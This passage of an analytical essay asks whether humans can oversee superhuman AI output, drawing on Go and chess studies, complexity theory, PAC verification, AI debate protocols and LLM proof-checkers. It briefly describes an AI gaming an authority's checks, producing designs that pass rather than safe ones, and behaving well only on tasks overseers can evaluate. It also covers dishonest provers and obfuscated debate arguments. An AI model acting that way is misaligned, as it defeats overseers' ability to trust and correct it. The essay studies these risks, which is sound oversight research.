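Memorizing the programs' moves may explain part of the professionals' improvement, but it can't easily explain all of it. When Shin and colleagues removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the rest showed a similar improvement. Players also got better at answering an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would not help. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, even though 99% of opening sequences were new to the records by move 21.

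The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so it can't prove that the programs caused the improvement. The timing makes it very likely, though, since it is hard to think of anything else that would have ended a 66-year plateau just then. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game because earlier work suggested that players learned from AI mostly in that part.

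Hughes and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people can raise their win rate against AlphaGo by learning from it. But Shin and colleagues measured the quality of moves in games between humans. Someone can improve by that measure and still lose every game to the program. They also didn't test whether each new version of a program helped players predict the next, as the formal definition of learnability requires. They show that experts can learn a good deal from a system they can't beat, which is encouraging for oversight but weaker than the premise.

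*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, argues that only a superhuman program can measure this kind of improvement, because a program at human level would not detect it. Relying on such a program is not a problem in Go, where KataGo's wins demonstrate its strength. An aviation authority that used one AI system to measure how well its inspectors were learning from another would first need some reason to trust the measurements.

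### Teaching new ideas to chess champions

Professional Go players chose for themselves what to study. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead tried to extract specific ideas from AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero had learned both chess and Go without seeing human games.

AlphaZero represents a chess position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues compared the continuations it preferred with weaker ones it had considered, and looked for simple patterns in the numbers that separated the two. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then tried that version on new ones. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then dropped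 27.1% of the remainder because the patterns did not distinguish AlphaZero's games well enough from human ones. Fewer than 2 candidates in 100 survived both steps. The rejected concepts were not necessarily impossible for people to learn, since many candidates were already familiar ideas or applied to only a single position.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a three-phase experiment. They first solved puzzles based on the concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players what the concepts were.

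All four players improved after studying AlphaZero's own solutions to similar puzzles. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47%) after it. One went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, while the player with the best initial score went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Even after the lesson, these players, who are among the best in the world, missed AlphaZero's move more often than they found it.

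One of the puzzles shows the difficulty. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which drew an enemy pawn forward, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance had weakened the black king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count this trades nine points of material for six, and it brings no immediate win. Strong players know each part of the plan, but the combination goes against principles they have relied on for years.

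The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, rather than teaching them a particular concept. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions for the same length of time would have helped separate the two explanations. The puzzles may also have varied in difficulty.

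All 13 concepts had passed the test with the AI student, but the players improved on 8, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Each concept had only a few puzzles, so some of the failures may be due to chance, but the result is a reason to be cautious about using one AI system to certify that people can learn from another.

Another difficulty for oversight is that nobody could fully say what the players had learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concepts but caution that their descriptions may not capture the concepts' depth. They also acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the examples of a single concept have in common. Chess players don't have to explain their moves, but an aviation authority usually has to give reasons for rejecting a design, and an inspector who had learned only from examples might not have any to give.

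### Experts and the person who signs off

These studies involve professionals and world champions. The four grandmasters were in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players, and even they may have learned only part of what Schut and colleagues tried to teach.

Hughes and colleagues expect an average Go player to find AlphaZero's play novel sooner than an expert does, and to stop learning from it while the expert still can. They offer this as an illustration and report no data on average players, but it is plausible, since beginners have similar trouble with textbooks written for specialists.

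The person who approves an artifact is rarely one of the field's best experts. A few aircraft designers might be able to understand an AI system's latest design, but the official who certifies it is in the position of the average player. The learnability premise is about whether that official can learn to understand it.

The official can ask the designers. An overseer can be an organization, so an aviation authority could meet the premise by employing people who can learn from the system and giving them the power to stop a design. But an official who only takes outside advice is judging the advisers rather than the design. That may be reasonable, since people rely on experts all the time. Relying on them is harder when only a handful of people can follow the work, especially if most of them work for the company that built the system.

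Expert time is also limited. Schut and colleagues gave each grandmaster only 36 to 48 puzzles because they expected each puzzle to need long analysis and did not want to overburden the players. An AI system can generate far more than 48 designs while a comparable group of engineers studies the first few.

### How far the lessons of games carry over

Games are an unusually favourable setting for learning from stronger systems. Hughes and colleagues say that people find AlphaGo's play novel and learnable largely because people invented the game. The rules are also fixed, which limits what a program can produce and means that a lesson a professional learned in 2017 still applies to the programs of 2021. By contrast, a system that designs aircraft might switch to a new material or fuel and make much of what its inspectors know irrelevant.

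People may also find it easier to learn from chess programs because the programs share some human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the internal representations of AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found limits to this overlap in a different program that plays at grandmaster level. The program's early stages of processing encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the later stages, which account for its superior play. The parts of a strong program that people recognize most easily may therefore not be the ones that make it strong.

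Quick feedback and a clear winner probably helped the Go professionals change their habits. Shin and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experts kept to a familiar solution when a better, unfamiliar one was available. But a Go professional who ignores a better opening will soon lose to someone who plays it. In other fields, a mistaken belief can last much longer. The effects of a new tax policy may take years to appear. Even then, nobody can rerun those years under the old policy, whereas KataGo could evaluate the alternative to every move.

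Among the other AI outputs an overseer might face, mathematical proofs are probably the most like games, because they also have fixed rules and a definite verdict. Designs and policies are less like games, so for them the results from Go and chess are better read as an indication of what the best experts can learn under nearly ideal conditions, provided they keep practising and think for themselves instead of relying on the program.

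An authority could repeat the chess experiment with its own inspectors to see how they compare. It could ask them to assess some of a system's designs, let them study the system's work, and then test them on designs they had not seen. Marking their answers would be difficult. Schut and colleagues could treat AlphaZero's moves as correct because its strength at chess was not in doubt, but an authority can't assume that a system's designs are safe when that is what it is trying to establish. It would need designs whose safety it had already settled in some other way, and there may be none among the most novel designs.

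## When checking is easier than finding

The argument's third premise is that judging an artifact takes less ability than producing it. People who defend it often appeal to complexity theory, which makes the idea precise for one kind of problem.

### Short certificates

Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no problems by how fast the effort of solving them grows with the length of the input. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that solves the problem in polynomial time can confirm a "yes" without using the certificate.

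Suppose a map shows 30 towns and the roads between some of them, and a traveller wants to know whether it is possible to visit every town exactly once and return to the start. Such a route is called a Hamiltonian cycle. There are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips. Some methods are much better than trying them all, but no known method is fast on every large map. The certificate is the route itself, and a checker confirms that each town appears once and that the 30 roads exist.

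The certificate makes checking fast because the checker doesn't have to search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training AI for tasks without exact checks, points out that anyone who can check solutions can also produce them, by proposing candidates and testing each one. The extra work in finding a solution is therefore the search. The P versus NP question is whether this search can be avoided in general, and most complexity theorists believe it can't.

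Membership in NP guarantees a short certificate only for "yes" answers. If the map has no Hamiltonian cycle, there may be no short way to show it, and a thousand failed attempts to find a cycle don't prove that none exists. This makes an overseer's job harder because safety claims are often claims that something does not exist, such as an input that crashes a program. One such input is a short certificate that the program has a bug, but there is no obvious short certificate that no input will ever crash it.

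### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that the appeal to NP assumes what it is meant to show. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The belief that P and NP differ therefore implies only that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve, not that an overseer's problems are in NP.

His counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints a single word and stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose that some program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text, and does the opposite, running for ever if H's answer is yes and stopping if it is no.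 When D receives its own text, it halts exactly if it doesn't halt, so H cannot exist.

The comparison is a little unfair to checking. The writer needs only one program and can choose an obvious one, while the checker has to deal with every program anyone could write. The program that prints one word is as easy to check as to write. But an overseer is in the checker's position, because someone else chooses what the overseer has to check. A commenter on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) makes this point about software, noting that people who write their own code can stay within what they understand, whereas people who review code have to cope with whatever the author did.

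The difficulty of checking also depends on what comes with the artifact. Someone who multiplies 83 by 97 knows that the result, 8,051, is the product of exactly two primes, but someone who receives only 8,051 has to factor it to confirm this. Factoring may be infeasible for a number with many hundreds of digits. If the producer also sends the two factors, the check is quick. An overseer can reasonably demand this kind of certificate if one exists and the system can find it.

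### Rejecting what one cannot check

Leike also mentions NP in his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, but most of his examples come from ordinary life. He points out that spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and that people can choose a smartphone without being able to build one. He grants exceptions such as encryption, where scrambling a message is much easier than breaking the code. He also doubts that anyone has a good way of evaluating economic policy. He cares most about alignment research, because if evaluating it is easier than doing it, people could hand much of it over to AI.

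Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave a similar defence in reply to Wentworth's halting example. He thinks most people's intuitions come from delegating work. It is easier to review a paper than to write one, and investigators often uncover a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compares the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is very hard to verify that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough, but the customer can just ask for a taller one. Similarly, an overseer who can't tell whether a program halts can ask for one that obviously does.

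This works if the overseer knows when it can't judge an output. Wentworth worries about artifacts that look fine but aren't, especially if the producer is searching for ways to get past the checker. He says that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that if missing one carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that under the same penalty nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching a fraud.

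Christiano accepts that an attacker has an advantage, because the attacker can hide one flaw anywhere while the defender has to look everywhere. But he expects other AI systems to do much of the looking, and thinks people can usually confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out. He looked at results from a contest for C programs that look innocent but do something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly with help. Wentworth replies that if some flaws were too subtle for people to recognize even with help, people would seldom know they had met one, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that such flaws don't exist. Christiano suggests looking instead for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm.

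For software, Christiano's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, because anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by exploiting it. The argument is harder to extend to a wing that will crack after ten thousand flights. Even for software, confirming one reported flaw doesn't show that there are no others, and an overseer usually wants to know whether there are others before approving something.

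Wentworth's broader answer is that some important properties are hard to check. Anyone can tell that a chair will hold them, but a badly placed chair and screen may give them a sore neck hours later, and they may not work out why. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* he predicts that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find faults he had overlooked and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. A commenter reports the opposite experience, that researching popular products mostly turns up clever features. Neither offers a systematic count.

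Wentworth also gives harder cases. Suppose 100 workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part does, and the company can't afford repeated full tests. If the launch fails, a worker may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether their own part was sound. In another case, a company outsources part of an app and receives a large amount of code. Tools can prove that code meets an exact specification, but he thinks writing the specification may take as much work as writing the code.

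In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says that people can't safely outsource a system's alignment if their survival depends on even one property that they can't easily check. His conclusion can therefore hold even if most properties are easy to check. The logic is right, but it leaves open which systems have such a property and whether a certificate could make it checkable.

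### "Easier" and "easy"

Another participant in that discussion objects that Wentworth's examples show at most that checking isn't easy, while Christiano's claim is that checking is easier than producing. The two claims do differ. If a design takes 10,000 days of skilled work to produce and 100 days to check, checking is a hundred times easier, but an authority that can spare only ten days still can't do it.

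Which claim matters depends on who is deciding. A customer choosing between buying a chair and building one should compare the two costs, and can accept a few hidden faults if a homemade chair would be worse. An aviation authority has to decide whether an aircraft may fly, and won't build one itself, so it needs checking to be affordable and reliable in absolute terms, which the third premise doesn't guarantee.

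Christiano's remedy, to reject whatever one can't check, gives the overseer a rule to follow when checking is too hard. The loss depends on what the overseer rejects. If the system can achieve nearly the same result with a simpler design, the authority loses little, and the developer has a reason to make designs that people can follow. But people would run an open-ended system largely to get artifacts they couldn't have made themselves, and those may also be the hardest to check. If the designs that would halve fuel consumption all depend on a principle that no inspector can assess, an authority that follows the rule stays safe by giving up most of what the system offers, while a competitor with a less careful authority may still use those designs.

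Requesting another design after each rejection also fails to correct for a check that makes mistakes. Suppose that 1% of a system's designs are sound, and that the authority's check passes half of the sound ones and 1% of the flawed ones. Out of 100,000 designs, 500 sound ones and 990 flawed ones would pass. About two-thirds of the approved designs would therefore be flawed, although the check catches 99% of flawed designs. Each new design comes from the same pool, so the first to pass still has about a two-in-three chance of being flawed. The odds could get worse if the developer trains the system on the authority's verdicts, since the system may then learn to produce designs that pass rather than designs that are safe.

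This last problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. In the discussion of Leike's essay *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one participant argues that evaluation isn't really easier than generation when Goodhart's law is the main difficulty. Another replies that this depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognizing a good idea is far easier than having it, while in fields that rely on complicated judgments the gap may be small. *Rubric Curriculum RL* includes a similar caveat about creative work, where checks are only approximate. Choosing outputs with such a check raises their expected quality but doesn't guarantee that any particular one is good.

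### How much data it takes to check a model

Computer scientists have measured the gap precisely for one task that is closer to an overseer's than finding a route on a map. The task is to check a model that someone else has trained on data. The theory starts from PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". A learner receives random labelled examples from an unknown source, such as scans marked healthy or ill, and picks a rule from a fixed class of rules. The rule's error rate is the chance that it mislabels a new example from the same source. The learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ,

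error rate of the chosen rule ≤ lowest error rate in the class + ε

where δ and ε are small numbers chosen in advance.

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAC verification, in which a prover has done the learning and a verifier must decide whether to trust the result. The verifier can draw some examples of its own and exchange messages with the prover. If the prover is honest, the verifier must end up with a rule that meets the condition above, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the prover is dishonest, then with the same probability the verifier must either reject or still end up with such a rule, even if the prover has unlimited computing power. The question is how many examples the verifier needs compared with a learner.

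When some rule in the class is perfect, checking a proposed rule can take far fewer examples than finding one. The verifier tests the proposed rule on fresh examples and counts the errors. The number of examples it needs is proportional to 1/ε² and doesn't depend on how complex the class is. A learner needs a number at least proportional to d/ε, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the class's complexity. It is the size of the largest set of examples that rules in the class can label in every possible way. The saving has no upper limit because d can be arbitrarily large.

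Checking a proposed rule is harder when nobody knows how good the best rule in the class is. The verifier can easily measure that a rule has an error rate of 15%, but whether 15% is good depends on how well the other rules in the class could do. The verifier therefore needs evidence that no rule in the class is much better, and a negative claim like this is hard to check.

For some classes the prover can supply that evidence. Take the rules that assign the label 0 to every number below some cut-off and the label 1 to every number above it. Suppose the prover shows that 10% of all examples are numbers below 50 with the label 1, and another 10% are numbers above 50 with the label 0. A rule that gets any of the first group right must have its cut-off below 50, so it gets the whole second group wrong. Every rule in the class therefore has an error rate of at least 10%. The verifier needs only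 a modest number of examples to confirm the two percentages, which establish that a proposed rule with an error rate of 11% is close to the best in the class.

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules made up of d separate cut-offs, with one such certificate for each. Checking the certificates one by one would take too many examples, so the verifier tests whether the examples as a whole are spread across the regions as the prover claims. That takes about √d examples, while learning takes about d. If d is 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the verifier needs 100 examples and the learner 10,000. The verifier's guarantee is weaker, allowing an error rate of up to twice the lowest possible plus ε, but they prove that learning to this weaker standard would still take nearly d examples.

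They also construct a class for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning. Each rule in it labels half of a large set of points 0 and the other half 1. Suppose the correct label is always 1, but some points come up more often than others. The best rule is then the one that labels the rarest points 0. To confirm that a proposed rule is close to the best, the verifier has to find out a lot about which points are rare, and that takes at least about d examples, whatever information the prover has. Learning takes about the same number, up to a logarithmic factor.

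Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that verification for a class of VC dimension d always takes at least about √d/ε² examples. Checking can therefore take far fewer examples than learning, but the number still grows with the complexity of the class. The saving may also be much smaller than this bound allows. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) gives the first protocols for rules that pick out k separate rectangular regions, and these need a number of examples that grows roughly as k to the power 6/7. For 10,000 regions that is about 2,700, again ignoring constants.

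These results are about labelling rules, not aircraft designs. They do show that the gap between checking and finding depends on the class of problems, and can be enormous, moderate or close to zero. They also suggest that an overseer should prefer a fixed standard rather than a comparison with other designs. Testing can show directly, at least in principle, whether a design fails less than once in a million flights, while judging whether it is the safest available requires knowledge of all the alternatives.

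### Help from a party nobody trusts

Without the prover's certificates, the verifier in the example with many cut-offs would need nearly d examples to estimate the lowest possible error rate. So an untrusted party can help someone who checks what it says, which is the main idea behind interactive proofs.

For example, a person who can't tell red from green may have two socks that look identical to them. A friend says the colours differ. The person shows the friend the socks, hides them behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and then shows them again and asks whether the socks have switched places. If the socks are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers are therefore good evidence that the colours differ, although the person still has no idea what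 the difference looks like.

Interaction of this kind greatly extends what a limited verifier can check. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2024) cites the theorem IP = PSPACE as evidence. By this theorem, a verifier with polynomial time and random coin tosses can check the answer to any problem solvable with polynomial memory, if the prover is powerful enough. Most complexity theorists think this class of problems is far larger than NP.

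An honest prover may need an unrealistic amount of computing power for this, so researchers also look for protocols in which an honest prover can be efficient. In one protocol from Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier asks the prover to label many examples and mixes in some whose labels it already knows. A dishonest prover can't tell which ones they are, so it risks getting caught. An overseer could do the same with an AI assistant, as long as it already knows the answers to some questions that look like the rest.

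Adding a second, competing prover also helps, but it can't fully replace evidence. *Refereed Learning* (2025) considers a verifier who has to choose between two models with the help of two provers, one of them dishonest. If the models differ on only one input, which makes up a thousandth of all cases, a verifier who sees only random labelled examples needs about a thousand of them. Until that input appears, the dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if the other model were correct. The verifier could decide immediately if it could choose which input to test.

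AI debate applies the idea of competing provers to human overseers. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and the one that objects can keep narrowing the dispute until a person can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over a large change to a program. The objecting system claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the argument narrows to which version of a software library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the code. If the debaters halve a computation of a million steps each round, they reach a single step in only twenty rounds.

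But the honest debater can narrow the dispute only if it knows roughly where the flaw is. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. It divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that at least one of the ten claims is false. Neither can tell which, because that would mean factoring the number, so the honest debater can't point to the flaw and may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and note that it also arose unprompted in earlier experiments.

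Their solution, which first appeared in 2025, gives the debaters different jobs. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until the question is small enough for a person to answer. The prover is rewarded for correctly spotting the estimator's mistakes. In the factoring example, the estimator can be certain that the argument fails while giving each range only a modest chance of being where it fails. If the prover can't locate the factors either, it has no mistake to point to.

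Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about this protocol in a 2026 version of their paper, which corrects an error in the earlier main theorem. An honest prover can win against any estimator if it knows the answers to all its subclaims and the argument is stable. For any dishonest prover, some estimator wins on average with not much more computing effort, even if the argument is unstable. Both results assume that the person at the end answers the small question correctly. Winning on average also may not be enough when an overseer faces a single artifact that it must judge correctly.

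An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims create only limited doubt about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong. Suppose that 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works. Two of the eight would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. For an argument with 100 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion is, in the worst case, certain to be wrong.

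Wentworth's product with 100 essential parts has this fragile structure, and so do many mathematical proofs. The protocol takes much less work than checking the whole argument only when ρ is well below the number of subclaims, so it helps little with arguments of this kind. If the prover can find no stable way to make a true argument, the protocol rejects it along with the false ones that look like it. This is the same remedy as Christiano's, and it has the same drawback.

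The protocol is also limited by the effort it can require from the estimator. The theorem's bound on that effort grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim at a given step, so for the 12 studies it grows by a factor of 2³⁶, or nearly 70 billion. An argument tends to be more stable when it rests on many independent pieces of evidence, but the protocol is practical only if each step has few pieces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rightly present the result as a step towards oversight of complex tasks.

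Leike's own proposal is less formal. People would first train an AI assistant on tasks they can evaluate without help. They would then use it to evaluate somewhat harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and so on. In his talk he reports an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they had critiques written by a language model, although the effect was still subtle. He says the difficult part is knowing when to trust the assistant. A capable assistant may recognize which tasks people can't evaluate and behave well only on the ones they can.

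### How well language models check

A language model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to tell Hamiltonian cycles in a graph from other orderings of the same vertices. On new graphs, it ranked a correct cycle above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time. When they asked it to produce a cycle, it never got one right, even on the graphs it had trained on.

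They also prove that this is possible in general for models of this type, whose score for an answer depends on how much more likely training has made it. For example, if training raises the probability of a correct route from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁹ and lowers the probability of the wrong ones, the scores are right, but the model will almost never write the correct route. The experiment supports the third premise in a case where an exact check exists, though the learned checker still made occasional mistakes that a few lines of ordinary code would have avoided.

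The evidence is mixed for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models had written to competition problems. Each model then checked its own solutions, and on nearly every problem it graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier may not have to be as powerful as the system it checks.

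But that comparison sets a low bar. A verifier that approved every step would be right on exactly the steps the model got right, so it would match the model's accuracy without catching a single error. Many of the weaker models that Pandit and colleagues tested approved nearly all the correct steps and nearly all the incorrect ones. The best verifier, GPT-5, did much better, averaging about 87% accuracy across correct and incorrect steps.

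Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, found cases where models seem better at writing proofs than at checking them. They tested models on undergraduate and doctoral mathematics, and had experts grade 888 proofs for the models to check. GPT-5.5 was the best at writing proofs. Only 2 of its 94 failed proofs failed because of structural errors, such as being incomplete, but it missed 25 such errors when checking other proofs. Overall, it passed about 27% of the invalid proofs. Claude Opus 4.8, the second-best at writing undergraduate proofs, passed about 62% of them.

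These figures show that being able to avoid an error doesn't guarantee being able to notice it in someone else's work. They don't show that checking a proof is harder than writing one, because Kong and colleagues deliberately chose proofs that were difficult for an automatic checker to classify, and scores for writing proofs aren't on the same scale as scores for checking them. On 31 doctoral problems that appeared in both tests, the models that wrote better proofs were generally better at rejecting invalid ones (rank correlation 0.78). That is a worry for any overseer much weaker than the system, since rejecting bad artifacts is the part of the job that matters most for safety.

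Training can weaken this link. Kong and colleagues trained a model that could prove only about 17% of the doctoral problems, using about 2,000 expert assessments of proofs and some repaired proofs. They had it check each proof eight times and accept the proof only if all eight checks agreed. On 94 new proofs it scored 82 out of 100, while GPT-5.5 scored 71. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller models checked competition proofs less consistently than leading ones and at most about 10% less accurately, and that better instructions could close the gap. Both results support the third premise, but they depend on experts who could already tell good proofs from bad.

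The gap can disappear when a question takes only recall, with no reasoning to work through. To check a stated date for a battle, a model without reference books has to know the date, which is also what it needs to answer the question itself. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that for factual questions the gap depends on how much the model has seen of the fact in training. It also cites work on other kinds of task where models are better at generating answers than at verifying them.

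All these tests supplied the checker with a criterion, such as a valid proof or a correct date. Someone has to write that criterion, which is itself a generation task. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that language models are better at judging a given answer than at specifying in advance which answers are acceptable, and that the tests they write tend to reject correct alternatives. An aviation authority likewise has to work out what a new type of aircraft must not do before anyone can check it.

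## Why predicting, understanding and judging an output are different abilities

The argument's second premise is that learning a system's artifacts enables the overseer to judge them. But learnability means only that the overseer can get better at predicting the artifacts. Two other abilities come between predicting an artifact and judging it. One is verifying it against a stated criterion. The other is understanding it, which here means being able to explain why it works and what would change if someone altered it.

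A new aircraft wing shows how the four abilities differ. Predicting the wing means being able to sketch it before the drawings arrive. Verifying it means being able to test whether it bears one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service. Understanding it means being able to explain why it bends where it does and what a stiffer material would do. Judging it means deciding whether people should fly on it, taking into account things that no rule covers.

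People can predict an output without understanding it, or understand it without being able to judge it, so an overseer who keeps learning will not necessarily become able to judge.

### A chemist who studies only solubility

Suppose an AI system designs a series of chemical compounds, and a chemist tries to predict how well each one will dissolve in water. Each compound adds a new chemical group to the previous compound. Every group raises or lowers the solubility by a fixed amount, which the chemist discovers by comparing the first compound that contains the group with the compound before it. The loss is the squared error in the predicted solubility.

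After studying t compounds, the chemist knows the effects of t groups, so compound T contains T − t unfamiliar groups. If the effects of these unfamiliar groups are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is T − t. The system is therefore open-ended for the chemist. The chemist also keeps up, because the expected loss is 1 just before each compound arrives.

Suppose the fortieth group is poisonous, which makes every compound from the fortieth onwards poisonous too. The chemist measures the solubility of compound 40, notes the effect of the new group, and predicts the solubility of compound 41 exactly as well as that of compound 39. The loss doesn't measure toxicity, so the chemist could study a thousand more compounds, learn from every one, and never find out that they are poisonous.

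A real chemist would probably not be so narrow. Compounds that dissolve in fat rather than water tend to build up in the body, so solubility is a clue to toxicity. But someone with the same record of predictions and no knowledge of toxicology would miss that clue.

Including toxicity in the loss helps, because the chemist then learns to predict what dose of each compound will kill a rat. But whether a compound is acceptable depends on its use as well as its toxicity. Doctors may give a cancer patient a drug so toxic that no regulator would allow it in a soft drink. The chemist may also predict toxicity by adding up the effects of a compound's chemical groups, without knowing how any of them harms a cell. If the system attaches a familiar group in an unfamiliar position, the chemist can't tell whether the sum is still accurate.

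### A correct proof that taught mathematicians little

In 2026 mathematicians saw several results verified without being understood. One concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A Millennium Prize Problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, asks whether these equations can break down. On September 8 OpenAI announced that its AI had found a scenario in which they do.

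About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript that the AI had drafted and a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean version passed the computer's check, and mathematicians agreed that the proof was correct.

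Two weeks later, they had learned very little from it. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the manuscript doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine, or how its ideas connect. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

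Understanding the equations matters beyond mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who was working on the same problem, hopes that deeper insight into them will provide new tools for studying complicated flows, which could lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift. An aircraft designer can't do much with the fact that the equations break down in one special scenario. It would be more useful to know why they do, and nobody can learn that from the computer's result.

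Mathematicians traditionally checked a proof by following it, so a referee who verified a proof also understood it. The proof checker Lean lets people verify a proof without understanding it. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports that researchers now use Lean as a time stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written up an explanation of it. Buckmaster held back one result because the Lean check had not finished.

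People can also understand an argument without having verified it. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, nobody understood it better than he did. As Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts, a reviewer then found a significant flaw, which took Wiles another year to fix. Experts relied on the corrected proof for about three decades before Anthropic finished formalizing the theorem in Lean in 2026. Peter Scholze, another leading mathematician, turned to Lean because he wanted to be sure that one of his own proofs was correct.

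### What Lean's kernel checks

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. The kernel checks that each step follows from earlier steps, or from a few basic axioms, by fixed logical rules. For example, given "every multiple of 4 is even" and "12 is a multiple of 4", it will accept "12 is even". It would accept the same step with nonsense words in place of "even" and "multiple of 4", because the rules concern only the form of the argument. The result therefore doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how they found it, or whether anyone can follow it.

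The most extreme test so far is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he discovered with Claude, the company's AI model.

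Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used along the way), with no explanatory comments. That is almost three times as much code as a Boeing 787 needs, according to *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante. Yet within a day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

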